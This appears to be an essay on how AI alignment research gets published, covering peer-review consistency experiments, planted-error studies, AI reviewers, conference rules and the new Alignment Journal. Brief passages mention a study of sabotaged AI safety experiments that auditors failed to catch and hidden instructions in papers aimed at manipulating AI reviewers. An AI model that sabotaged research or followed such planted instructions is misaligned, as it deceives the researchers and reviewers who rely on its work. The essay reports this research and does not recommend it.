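Suppose a philosopher finishes a paper in October 2026 about when a language model's false statement counts as a lie. She plans to apply for permanent jobs in October 2027, and her fellowship ends in summer 2028. She could post the paper on the Alignment Forum, present it at a machine learning workshop, or send it to a famous philosophy journal that takes a year to decide.

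If she posted on the forum, people would read her work the same day. Some of them might work at a nonprofit that was hiring, and someone who trains language models might point out that she had misunderstood how they learn. At a workshop, she would meet machine learning researchers who could become co-authors. But most philosophy hiring panels would give her little credit for either.

The famous journal would reply just as she was applying. If it accepts 5% of papers like hers, she has a 95% chance of having no acceptance to list. If she instead tried less famous journals that each decide in four months and accept 20%, she could try three in the same year and have a 49% chance of at least one acceptance. The famous journal is then the better choice only if its acceptance would help her nearly ten times as much. The 49% is probably too high, though, because the calculation assumes the three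 decisions are independent, and a flaw that puts off one referee may put off the others.

She can present the paper at a non-archival workshop and still submit it to a journal. Thornley and Gallow both posted drafts online and then published in *Philosophical Studies*. If she posts a draft on the forum, a referee might recognize it, which would weaken anonymous review, but she could use readers' criticisms to improve the paper before submitting it.

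The larger drawback is the time a researcher spends rewriting. Philosophy referees may want ten pages on earlier accounts of lying, while forum readers may want an experiment. If she would be just as happy at a nonprofit as in academia, she could skip the ten pages and start her next paper. A special issue might also suit her, since guest editors work to a timetable. *Philosophical Studies* accepted Thornley's article about five months after the deadline for its AI safety issue.

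### Does journal credit distract people from better questions?

A more serious worry is that a researcher will choose her next question to please referees. A puzzle in decision theory has an established literature and plenty of qualified reviewers, while a question about how training might produce deception depends on disputed facts and may not clearly fit any journal. If she needs three articles for tenure, she has a reason to work on the puzzle even if she thinks the other question matters more.

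One commenter on the 2021 forum post accepted this kind of pressure as a condition of belonging to a prestigious field. A better reason to accept it is that tenure lasts much longer than the work on any one paper. A philosopher who spends eight years writing what referees like might then have 25 years to study whatever she wants. She could also referee unusual papers, advise governments with the authority of a professor, and decide whom her department hires. A researcher who moves from one two-year grant to another also has to please someone, possibly for her whole career.

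But people don't always return to the questions they put off. After eight years, the philosopher will know the decision theory literature best, and her reputation and invitations will come from it. Even with tenure, she would have PhD students who need publishable papers.

The answer also depends on how soon the important decisions about AI will come. If she gets a job in the United States in 2028, she will probably come up for tenure around 2034. That is a reasonable wait if she works on a question that will still be open then, such as what it means for a machine to have goals. Waiting that long makes much less sense if she has an idea for testing whether the next generation of models is deceptive.

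## Overloaded conferences, tests of peer review and the case for journals, 2014–2026

Universities and companies treat acceptance at NeurIPS as evidence that a paper is good. In 2014 and 2021, the conference's organizers measured how much acceptance depends on luck by sending some submissions to two separate committees.

### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers randomly into two groups and divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups had the right expertise. Authors knew their paper was in the experiment, because they had to answer two sets of reviews. NeurIPS accepted the paper if either committee wanted it. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

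| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, which was below the figure of about 30% that people had forecast. But most of the agreement was about rejections. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, so rerunning the whole conference would have replaced about half of its program.

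The 2021 organizers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%, and that each again rejected about half of what the other accepted. If the committees had picked papers at random, at the same acceptance rates, they would have disagreed on about 39% of papers in 2014 and 35% in 2021. The real committees disagreed about two-thirds as often in both years. So NeurIPS's roughly fivefold growth between 2014 and 2021 had not made its decisions noticeably more arbitrary, although the conference has more than doubled in size since then.

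Suppose that in 2014 both committees were certain to reject the same 83 of the 166 papers, and each tossed its own coin for each of the other 83. On average, they would both accept about 21 papers, disagree on about 42 and both reject about 104. The actual numbers were 22, 43 and 101. Under this model, a paper in the better half would have a 50% chance of getting into one conference and an 88% chance of getting into at least one of three.

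But the table fits other assumptions equally well. Suppose 16 papers were certain to get in, 16 were certain to fail, and each of the remaining 134 had a one-in-five chance with each committee. The committees would then agree to accept about 21 papers, disagree on about 43 and agree to reject about 102. A paper among the 134 would have only a 49% chance of getting in within three attempts.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores reflected something the reviewers agreed on, and the other half was the individual reviewer's opinion. If a paper is accepted when the average of three such scores puts it in the top 23%, a paper that is really better than 90% of submissions has about a 77% chance of getting in, one that is better than 75% has a 38% chance, and a middling one has a 7% chance. The real process was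 probably a bit noisier, since Cortes and Lawrence's own simulation predicted that the committees would agree on 63% of accepted papers, but they agreed on 50%.

On any of these versions, researchers can reasonably resubmit a decent rejected paper to the next conference unchanged. Many do, so reviewers have to assess the same paper again.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked what happened to the papers over the next seven years. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, those with higher scores got more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The first conclusion seems right, but the second is a little harsh, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to see in a narrow range.

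They also warn against making consistency the goal, since two committees that both chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly. When reviewers make mistakes, some variety in those mistakes can keep one type of paper from being rejected every time. That is some comfort to alignment researchers, because if every reviewer shared the same low opinion of conceptual work, the committees would agree more and the field would be worse off.

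Repeating the experiment requires thousands of extra reviews. *The Review Lottery* (2026) tries to avoid this by using ordinary ICLR review data from 2017 to 2025 to estimate the noise. Its simulation of two committees with three reviewers each produces about the same disagreement rate that NeurIPS measured in 2021. If the method holds up, outsiders could measure each year how arbitrary a conference's decisions are, provided the conference publishes its reviews.

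### Planted mistakes

Two committees can also agree because both missed the same mistake. Measuring that requires knowing where the mistakes are, so researchers have planted some.

The best-known tests come from medicine. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent them one after another to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They had some reason to be careful, because they knew the papers were part of a study, as Schroter and colleagues (2004) wrote in an earlier report on the trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*.

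An editor usually has two or three reports. If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance of noticing each error, three reviewers would find about 64% of the errors. The true figure must be lower, because reviewers find the same easy errors. Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, meaning that the researchers had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

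The BMJ reviewers who attended a training workshop or got a self-taught package did not do much better than those who got no training. Both trained and untrained reviewers took a little under two hours per paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomized trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of reports, though the trials varied a lot.

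In an earlier trial, published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues hid the authors' names from some reviewers and required some to sign their reports. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, and neither measure affected that number. However, reviewers who didn't know the authors' names were less likely to recommend rejection. On this evidence, double-blind review doesn't help reviewers find mistakes, though it may make decisions fairer.

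These counts probably make reviewers look worse than they are. Times Higher Education printed a letter from someone who had unknowingly reviewed a doctored BMJ paper. The reviewer had told the editors that the paper had several fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if anyone wanted a complete list. That would have counted as three errors found and the rest missed, though an editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. The excuse is weaker for reviewers who recommended accepting or revising the doctored papers, since they found fewer errors.

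### Mistakes in published AI papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit of errors that peer review missed in AI papers. It used a checker built from OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, a faulty proof, or a number in the text that contradicts a table.

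| | NeurIPS | ICLR | TMLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged mistakes per paper | 4.68 | 4.49 | 5.28 |
| Papers with a possibly substantive mistake | 30.8% | 23.8% | 36.0% |

Most of the mistakes were small, but some were not. One ICLR paper from 2020 compared two probability distributions in a mathematically incorrect way, which invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. The mistake was in an appendix, and many venues don't require reviewers to read appendices.

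The checker was often wrong. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Together, these figures suggest that a typical paper contains six or seven real mistakes, but the estimate is crude because the planted mistakes may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones. Minor mistakes were also hard to distinguish from substantive ones. The human checkers called 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive and the AI called 76, but they agreed on only 62.

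TMLR comes out worst in the comparison, which doesn't fit the view that journals check papers better. But TMLR has no page limit, and longer papers have more room for errors. Bianchi and colleagues controlled for length only at NeurIPS, by rerunning the checker on the first ten pages. Without a similar check for TMLR, the comparison can't show that its reviewers are less careful, though it doesn't support the idea that they are more careful either.

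### Would reviewers do better on safety papers?

The BMJ's 29% can't be assumed to apply to alignment research. Medical reviewers have no way to rerun a clinical trial, but someone reviewing the detector for hidden goals might be able to download the code and test it. On the other hand, medicine has had decades to agree on what a sound trial looks like. Safety researchers haven't agreed on how to show that a model is deceptive, so reviewers have no checklist to use.

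Two of the medical findings seem more likely to transfer than the overall rate. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were particularly bad at noticing errors about a study's context. The importance of a safety experiment depends heavily on context, such as whether a hidden goal that researchers planted resembles one that might arise by accident. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a test in which 68% of reviewers of a made-up manuscript didn't realize that its results failed to support its conclusions. Safety papers can also claim too much, as the containment proof in JAIR did.

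The closest test on safety research used records of experiments instead of finished papers. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors mostly couldn't tell which experiments an expert had sabotaged. Honest mistakes should be easier to find because nobody is hiding them, but a journal's referees usually see far less than those auditors did.

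A proper test would resemble the BMJ's. An editor could take a few accepted alignment papers, remove a necessary comparison from one, break a proof in another, broaden a claim in a third, and see whether the referees notice. *Tampered ML* (2026) does part of this. It plants realistic flaws in experiments from published machine learning papers and uses them to test AI models. The people who check that each flaw is real and serious see the original and altered designs side by side, so their job is much easier than a referee's.

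### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems are an obvious thing to try if human reviewers have too many papers and miss most mistakes. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) write that reviewing by language models reached production scale in 2026. They planted 180 errors in 15 recent machine learning preprints. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given very long instructions, found 81% of the errors, and the team's own system, Skepthical, found 77%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on papers without planted errors.

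Those numbers are much better than the BMJ's, but the errors were of a different kind, including flipped signs, misquoted citations and percentages that added up to more than 100. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out novelty and significance. Results also varied greatly between systems. Two open-weight models built for reviewing, one of them fine-tuned on about 79,000 conference reviews, found less than 3% of the errors. Their small size may explain some of this, but the result still suggests that a model can learn to write like a conference reviewer without learning to find errors.

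Results are worse when the error is in the logic. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports tests on 115 papers with planted errors, each of which altered a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system mentioned a planted error in 27% of the papers. The models behind these systems were weaker than GPT-5.5. In some cases the system recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of its final review.

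Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This is worrying for safety research, because safety experiments are often flawed by a comparison that nobody ran. For instance, Betley and colleagues' study of insecure code would have been much weaker without the models trained on the same code requested for innocent reasons, and a reader who had never thought of that comparison wouldn't have noticed it was missing.

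The prompt also matters. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws in 13 papers when asked simply to review them, but did better when told to look for errors. Given these findings, it makes sense for an AI checker, which cost Bianchi and colleagues less than 50 cents a paper, to look for wrong numbers and broken formulas while human reviewers spend their two hours on what the paper left out and whether it claims too much.

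Conferences have reason to worry that reviewers will leave the whole review to language models. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues let reviewers make broad but limited use of these models if the paper's authors consent. They also planned to give authors an AI system that comments on drafts before the deadline. This seems the better use of AI, since authors can fix a wrong formula before anyone else has to read it.

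### Rationing reviewers

ICLR received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 for its 2026 meeting, according to Bianchi and colleagues. ICLR's organizers say much of the growth came before AI tools were good enough to do serious research, and that a field with many more newcomers than experts will run short of reviewers with or without AI. But they say modern AI systems can generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't verify the claims in them. They point to complaints by the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models, about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability", a dig at interpretability research.

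ICML responded with a rule for 2026 against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. Agarwal and colleagues require authors to treat all their own ICML submissions as prior work. Suppose the researchers with the detector write three papers, one each about models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each paper must cite and discuss the other two in its main text and include anonymous copies of them, so that reviewers can see how much each one adds. If the authors leave this out, ICML may desk-reject the three papers or everything else they submitted.

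If a paper turns out to be low-quality AI output, or contains hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI reviewer, ICML may reject every paper by any of its authors, including a group leader who knew nothing about it. This gives senior researchers a strong reason to read the papers they put their names on. It also makes it riskier for them to mentor many newcomers at once, and a lot of people enter safety research through that kind of mentoring.

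ICLR's 2027 rules allow each author at most 20 papers, and only one on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the program committee, and about 40% of these had authors with several such papers. The organizers desk-rejected a quarter of the submissions with no author on the committee and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers.

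The cap of 20 will probably make little difference by itself, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. It is also meant to support the one-paper limit. Newcomers can get around that limit by adding a qualified reviewer as an author, and the cap restricts how many papers each reviewer can be added to. ICLR's organizers admit that the rules create a market for such "gift authorships" and ask people to report offers.

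They also admit that the one-paper limit will restrict some established researchers from other fields, who are common in safety research. A philosopher and an economist who have published widely, but never at a machine learning conference, could submit only one joint paper to ICLR. TMLR's quota doesn't depend on where people have published before, so they could submit at least three joint papers a year there.

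### From journals to conferences

The boards of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML jointly run the Journal-to-Conference track, which gives some JMLR and TMLR papers a conference audience. Under ICLR's rules, a TMLR paper needs a J2C, Featured or Outstanding certification, while any JMLR paper qualifies. The rules also exclude papers that extend work their authors already published at a conference, and authors can present a paper through the track only once.

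Nobody reviews the paper again. Authors fill in a form, and each conference accepts every eligible request until its 150 places are full. Accepted papers normally get a poster session but don't go into the conference's proceedings, because they already have a version of record. For the 2026 meetings, the journal must have published the paper on or after January 1, 2025. The cutoff moves forward a year every January, so authors have almost two years to use the track if their paper comes out in January, but only about one if it comes out in December.

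The track is small, with 450 places a year across the three conferences, less than a tenth of the ordinary papers that NeurIPS alone accepted in 2025. Demand also seems modest so far, since the 88 journal papers on the NeurIPS list for December 2026 fill under two-thirds of its places. TMLR authors who need the audience can't count on it, because they don't know whether they will get the certification until the journal decides.

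ICML has also loosened the link between publishing a paper and presenting it. In 2026 it no longer required authors to attend, so an accepted paper could appear in the proceedings without a poster or talk. Researchers can also now present journal publications at conferences. Overcrowding is slowly bringing about part of the separation between publication and presentation that critics called for, without success, from 2009 to 2012.

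### The same tired reviewers

The obvious objection to moving papers into journals is that it doesn't add any reviewers. Most of the people TMLR invites to review already owe reviews to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Conferences can also force them to review. ICML requires anyone who submits four or more papers to serve in some role, and may reject all the papers of a reviewer who fails to do the work. Reviewers will tend to put a journal that relies on goodwill last, and TMLR's editors were already complaining in 2024 that they couldn't find reviewers who answered.

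Still, the number of reviewers matters less than the number of reviews needed per published paper. Assuming three reviews per submission, NeurIPS at its 2025 acceptance rate needs about 12 reviews for every paper it accepts. TMLR, which accepts 69% of the papers it reviews through to a decision, needs about four. Much of that difference comes from TMLR's lower bar for importance, and reviews that lead NeurIPS to reject a paper for good reasons are still useful. But if decisions on borderline papers are close to random, a good part of the conference workload is re-reviewing papers that an equally competent committee would have accepted the first time.

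Journal reviews take more work per paper, because reviewers also read revisions and some papers are very long. An easier route to acceptance may also attract papers that nobody would otherwise have submitted. Journals save effort overall only if they prevent enough resubmissions, and nobody has measured how many TMLR prevents.

The experiments don't show that journal reviewers are better at spotting mistakes. Reviewers at the BMJ, itself a journal, missed about two-thirds of the major errors. A journal's advantage is that once someone has spotted a mistake, the editor can hold the paper back until the authors fix it.

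## The Alignment Journal, 2026

The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal only for alignment research, plan to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a review. They also want a reviewer to write a public summary of each accepted paper. They tried both ideas on a smaller scale at a conference.

### Two sets of conference papers

ILIAD is a series of conferences on alignment with a mathematical focus. About 120 people attended the first one in Berkeley in 2024, and its proceedings, containing nine papers, came out more than eight months later. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, wrote that the process should take two months at most. They had randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organizers' main doubt had been whether enough people would submit papers, and enough did.

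ILIAD's organizers wanted to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. Some academics thought alignment researchers reinvented old ideas and ignored the literature, while some alignment researchers thought academics were slow and avoided the hard problems. The organizers saw a lot of truth in both complaints. They cited game theory and cybernetics as fields that had benefited from a conference followed by a journal.

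For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the founders offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for writing the public summary. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so the total cost per paper, including the summary, was about $850. The first reports came promptly, but reviewers were slow to reply after the conference, which the founders think may be a reason to tie payment to the whole discussion. They acknowledge that the conference deadline could explain the prompt reports. When they described the trial in April 2026, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their feedback. The trial therefore showed that people would review on these terms, but it did not show that the money made them faster or more careful.

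### From announcement to invitations

The managing editors, physicist Jess Riedel and research scientist Dan MacKinlay, announced the Alignment Journal in early 2026. By early September they had a board, and the journal had begun inviting submissions of selected papers. The editors planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Searches show no notice of the opening and no published paper, but search engines can be slow to pick up new pages, so the journal may already be open.

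Eight senior editors have the final say on scholarly matters. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT; Vanessa Kosoy, who looks for mathematical guarantees that an AI agent is safe; and Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London. The senior editors will usually recruit an action editor to handle each paper. Seven people advise the journal on strategy. They don't normally handle papers, but some may hear complaints against the editors. The advisers include Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Tsimerman, an OpenAI researcher who won the 2026 Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

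The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed. NTT Research, where Riedel works, provides in-kind support. For now the journal legally belongs to Principles of Intelligence, which runs the PIBBSS research fellowship, but the editors expect to make it an independent nonprofit. They don't plan to charge authors or readers.

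### Why not another conference?

The Alignment journal's founders say that machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities and too little on long-term understanding, and that their reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated. Some good alignment research appears at workshops, but the founders say that workshops filter papers poorly, are expensive to attend and don't offer formal publication.

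The founders considered starting their own conference. Its deadlines would have pushed people to finish their work, and its authors could have reviewed one another's papers. But authors would have had to wait for the next deadline, and organizing the event would have taken a lot of work unrelated to review. The founders also wanted reviewers from neighboring fields, who wouldn't be among the authors. Assigning reviews among the authors had gone wrong in the first ILIAD proceedings, which supports this last point.

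They also say that alignment has no good venue among existing conferences, which is only partly true because the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs an alignment track at its main conference. AAAI (2025) published 586 pages of papers from that track, or about 65 papers if they averaged nine pages. Still, a nine-page conference paper is an awkward format for a long proof or a conceptual argument.

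### A summary by someone who has read the paper

The journal publishes a *reviewer abstract* of one to three paragraphs alongside the authors' own abstract. It explains what the paper does, how it relates to earlier work, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. The founders chose this format because they dislike both secret reviews and long public discussions. Reviewers for ODYSSEY were instructed to describe a problem instead of calling the paper weak, so that readers could judge for themselves.

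The decision theorist Abram Demski's ODYSSEY paper shows what a reviewer abstract can add. The paper is about when an agent that follows updateless decision theory would have no reason to replace that theory, which is related to the functional decision theory that Levinstein and Soares defended. In the paper's own abstract, Demski calls earlier proofs unsatisfying because they relied on strong assumptions, and offers a new attempt. In the reviewer abstract, Daniel Alexander Herrmann warns that Demski's theorems also "rely on strong assumptions". Someone who had read only Demski's abstract would probably have expected the new proofs to avoid them.

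Another example is a theorem in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) about when a very wide neural network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs. This depends on the activation function $f$, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to the number it receives. Suppose a neuron receives independent, normally distributed numbers $u$ and $v$ for two different inputs. In a simple network, the correlation between the two inputs in the next layer is proportional to the average of $f(u)f(v)$. Because $u$ and $v$ are independent, this equals the square of the average of $f$, so the correlation disappears only if $f$ averages zero. The popular function $\max(0, z)$ fails because it averages about 0.40, but subtracting that average fixes the problem.

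An anonymous reviewer called this result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one, and explained the conjecture that Dunbar and Aaronson based on it. Loosely, the conjecture is that if a network has a certain very unlikely property, there is a short explanation of why. The paper is worth reading for someone who wants a precise goal for interpretability, but not for a specialist looking for new mathematics.

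Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer abstract, but if they can't get it changed, they may withdraw the paper, even after acceptance. Reviewers might soften a fair criticism to avoid a withdrawal that would waste everyone's work. The founders report very little conflict at ODYSSEY, but its authors had less to lose from an unflattering summary because they were free to publish the same work again elsewhere.

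### What a review pays

The founders' suggested starting point is $100 plus $20 a page, not counting appendices. An excellent review doubles that. Reviewers get another $100 for each week they finish before the four-week deadline, and $300 for the reviewer abstract. For a paper of $p$ pages, that comes to

$$\text{pay} = q(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300s$$

where $q$ is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, $w$ is the number of weeks saved, and $s$ is 1 if the reviewer writes the abstract and 0 if not.

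| Review | Base | Quality | Speed | Abstract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pages, standard, one week early | $500 | – | $100 | – | $600 |
| 20 pages, excellent, two weeks early, with abstract | $500 | $500 | $200 | $300 | $1,500 |
| 5 pages, standard, two weeks early | $200 | – | $200 | – | $400 |
| 5 pages, excellent, on time | $200 | $200 | – | – | $400 |

Reviewers earn more for care than for speed on a long paper, but on a five-page paper, finishing two weeks early pays as much as writing an excellent review. The rule about appendices could also cause trouble for a journal meant to publish theorems, because a reviewer who spends a day on a 30-page proof in an appendix earns nothing extra. The founders say they may need guidelines on how to count pages in such cases.

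They consider it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 on reviewing each paper, roughly three and a half times what ODYSSEY spent. They compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 they say it costs to produce a typical American research paper. But the journal must also pay reviewers for the papers it rejects. If it accepted one in four of the papers it reviewed, it would spend about $12,000 on reviewing for each paper it published. A small journal with donors can afford that, but TMLR, which receives about 150 submissions a month, would need more than $5 million a year to pay $3,000 per submission.

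The founders worry that payment could make people less willing to review as a favor to their field. They cite Israeli nurseries that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. Reviewers might also argue about whether their work was "excellent", and editors might reward their friends. The $300 for the abstract gives reviewers a small reason to recommend acceptance, since only accepted papers get one. The editors could fix this by paying for a draft abstract whether or not they accept the paper.

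Some people can't take the money, including many government scientists and foreign graduate students on education visas. They could direct it to a charity, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive. The founders promise to change or drop the payments if they do harm, but harm may be hard to detect because a journal with a few dozen papers a year has too few reviews to show anything but a large effect.

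### Volunteers and names

The editors plan to publicly announce each paper that passes an editor's first check, so that any researcher can volunteer to review it. The editor still chooses the reviewers. The journal *SciPost Physics* already invites reports this way. PeerJ does something similar with its *List of manuscripts available for review volunteers*, but includes only papers whose authors have agreed.

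Volunteers are likely to be interested in the paper, which the random method that preceded ODYSSEY couldn't ensure, but they may also be the author's friends or rivals. The founders expect this to cause no more bias than letting authors suggest reviewers, as many journals do. If a paper appears on the list but is never published, anyone can work out that the journal rejected it, which is a drawback for authors.

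Reviewers know who wrote the paper because the journal requires a preprint with the authors' names on it. Under the plan from April, authors don't learn who reviewed their paper unless the journal accepts it, in which case the journal will normally publish the reviewers' names. This rewards good reviewers and embarrasses careless ones, but it may also expose a junior researcher who argued against a senior researcher's paper. Editors can keep a name secret in unusual cases, and this should probably count as one.

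Reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous, although the authors may publish the discussion if they think it was unfair. The founders concede that a reviewer could still get a good paper rejected without being identified.

### AI tools

The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use language models as they like, provided they take responsibility for the result. In a post about the journal's plans for AI, the founders say they would rather change people's incentives than try to enforce a ban. ICML lets reviewers use language models only within limits and with the authors' consent.

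The editors will use AI mostly before peer review, to find errors that an editor can quickly confirm. If this proves accurate, the system might later return papers directly to their authors, who could consider the criticism and resubmit. The founders also want language models to suggest reviewers, especially people in other fields whom the editors don't know. This seems sensible because an editor can easily ignore a bad suggestion.

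The editors may also buy a detailed AI report on each paper for about $30, but they would show it to reviewers only after the reviewers had submitted their own reviews. Some evidence supports using such reports to supplement human review. AAAI's 2026 conference provided an AI review for each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers. In a survey afterward, respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. But 49% of reviewers said the AI had missed things a person would catch, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation.

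*Mirror* is a separate journal of interpretability research in which language models do all the research and write all the papers.

### What the editors will turn away

The journal has three criteria for acceptance:

- **Correctness.** The proofs, methods and arguments must hold up, and serious caveats must be prominent, in the abstract if necessary. If the authors haven't shared the code or data that others would need, the reviewer abstract should say so.
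- **Insight.** The paper must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems. A higher score on a benchmark isn't enough, but the paper doesn't have to be strictly new.
- **Value.** It should be "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers".

The third criterion is much stricter than TMLR's, which requires only that some readers would be interested. The subject doesn't have to be popular, though, since a paper with five readers could pass if nobody had written anything more useful for them.

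The editors also want a paper's main claim to matter even after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". They expect to reject the following without review: benchmarks and datasets; evaluations of what models can or tend to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance; interpretability findings with no formal claim about what they establish; training methods supported mainly by performance; attacks and defenses that ignore theory; position papers without a strong technical or conceptual contribution; and surveys "without deep synthesis". They are also unlikely to review work on governance or computer security for now.

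This would exclude much of the research that safety teams currently publish. Here is how some of the papers from earlier sections would probably fare:

| Paper | Likely outcome | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Thornley's shutdown theorems | In scope | The theorems don't depend on a particular model |
| *Causal Abstraction* | In scope | It defines what interpretability claims mean |
| Cloud and colleagues on hidden traits | In scope | They have a theorem as well as experiments |
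| Anwar and colleagues' 18 challenges | Doubtful | The editors would have to find the synthesis deep enough |
| McKenzie and colleagues on inverse scaling | Doubtful | The tests would need a conceptual advance |
| ARES, for repairing safety training | Out of scope | The evidence is mostly benchmark results |
| Schuett on internal audit | Out of scope for now | It is about governance |

It is less clear whether Betley and colleagues' study of insecure code fits the journal's scope. The editors welcome "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", but the finding depends on how particular models behaved. The study would probably qualify if the authors presented it as evidence about how training generalizes, but might not if they presented it as a set of misbehavior rates. The alignment track at AAAI (2026) opens with a paper on AURA, a "risk-aware" technique for aligning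 language models. A paper of that kind would need more than good test results to satisfy the Alignment Journal's editors.

The founders deliberately kept the scope narrow. They wrote in *An Alignment Journal* that they wanted work that deserved closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but did not suit a machine learning conference. A benchmark paper can already go to NeurIPS, and a careful experiment with modest results can go to TMLR. The founders also have few editors and think they can review a field well only if they have a good editor in it. Their reasoning is sound, but the journal will leave the evaluations that companies rely on when they release a model to the same overloaded reviewers.

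The journal welcomes negative results, including impossibility theorems, refutations of published results and attempts at a formal theory that failed for a clear reason. But when a reader of the first announcement asked about replications of experiments, one of the founders said the journal had no plans to accept them yet.

### Philosophy, funding and insiders

Another reader asked whether the journal would publish very speculative philosophy. The founders replied that starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered would be pointless, but that a new mathematical journal could lose credibility if people thought part of it was soft. They suggested that separate sections might help and asked for examples of papers the journal should accept.

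The scope the journal published in September includes moral philosophy and any "conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Gallow's paper on random desires would fit. The scope is less suited to people still working out what the right concepts are, and such people wrote much of the early alignment literature.

An AI company might offer the journal money in the hope of making its own kind of research more prestigious. One of the founders said that company funding would probably bring more risk of bias, and more appearance of it, than it was worth. The founder thought donations from current or former employees were more likely and was willing to consider them. Ideally, the journal would have many different funders, as arXiv does.

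Company researchers already help run the journal, so refusing company money wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Tsimerman works at OpenAI. A strong board would be hard to assemble without such people. But the editors need clear rules about who handles papers that come from DeepMind or criticize it. In April the founders still listed their policy on conflicts of interest as undecided.

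A reader also objected that the first announcement seemed to address LessWrong users instead of researchers in general, citing phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact". The founders said this was just how they talked and promised to use more conventional language. The vocabulary is easier to change than the journal's stated purpose, which is to help people design a superintelligent AI aligned with human values. A statistician who doubts that anyone will build one may not see why they should spend a week reviewing for the journal.

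### Giving a good paper to a new journal

Publication in the journal is archival, so authors cannot also publish the same work at NeurIPS. The founders acknowledge that this may deter people. They considered making the journal non-archival, which would have let authors get reviews and then publish elsewhere, but decided that archival publications get more respect. The healthy number of submissions to ILIAD is weak evidence of demand for the journal, because those authors could still publish the same work elsewhere.

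Authors can still submit an expanded version of a conference paper if they add something substantial. Restoring a proof omitted from the conference version doesn't count. If NeurIPS had published the detector paper, the researchers would need to add something like a new theorem without the original assumption that the test models were independent.

The founders hope that well-known editors, awards for the best papers and signed reviewer abstracts will build the journal's reputation. Formal recognition will probably take longer. Articles will have permanent identifiers from the start, but indexing may take years, as it did for TMLR. The founders say they will continue the journal only if researchers find it useful, and that accepted papers will stay online even if it closes.
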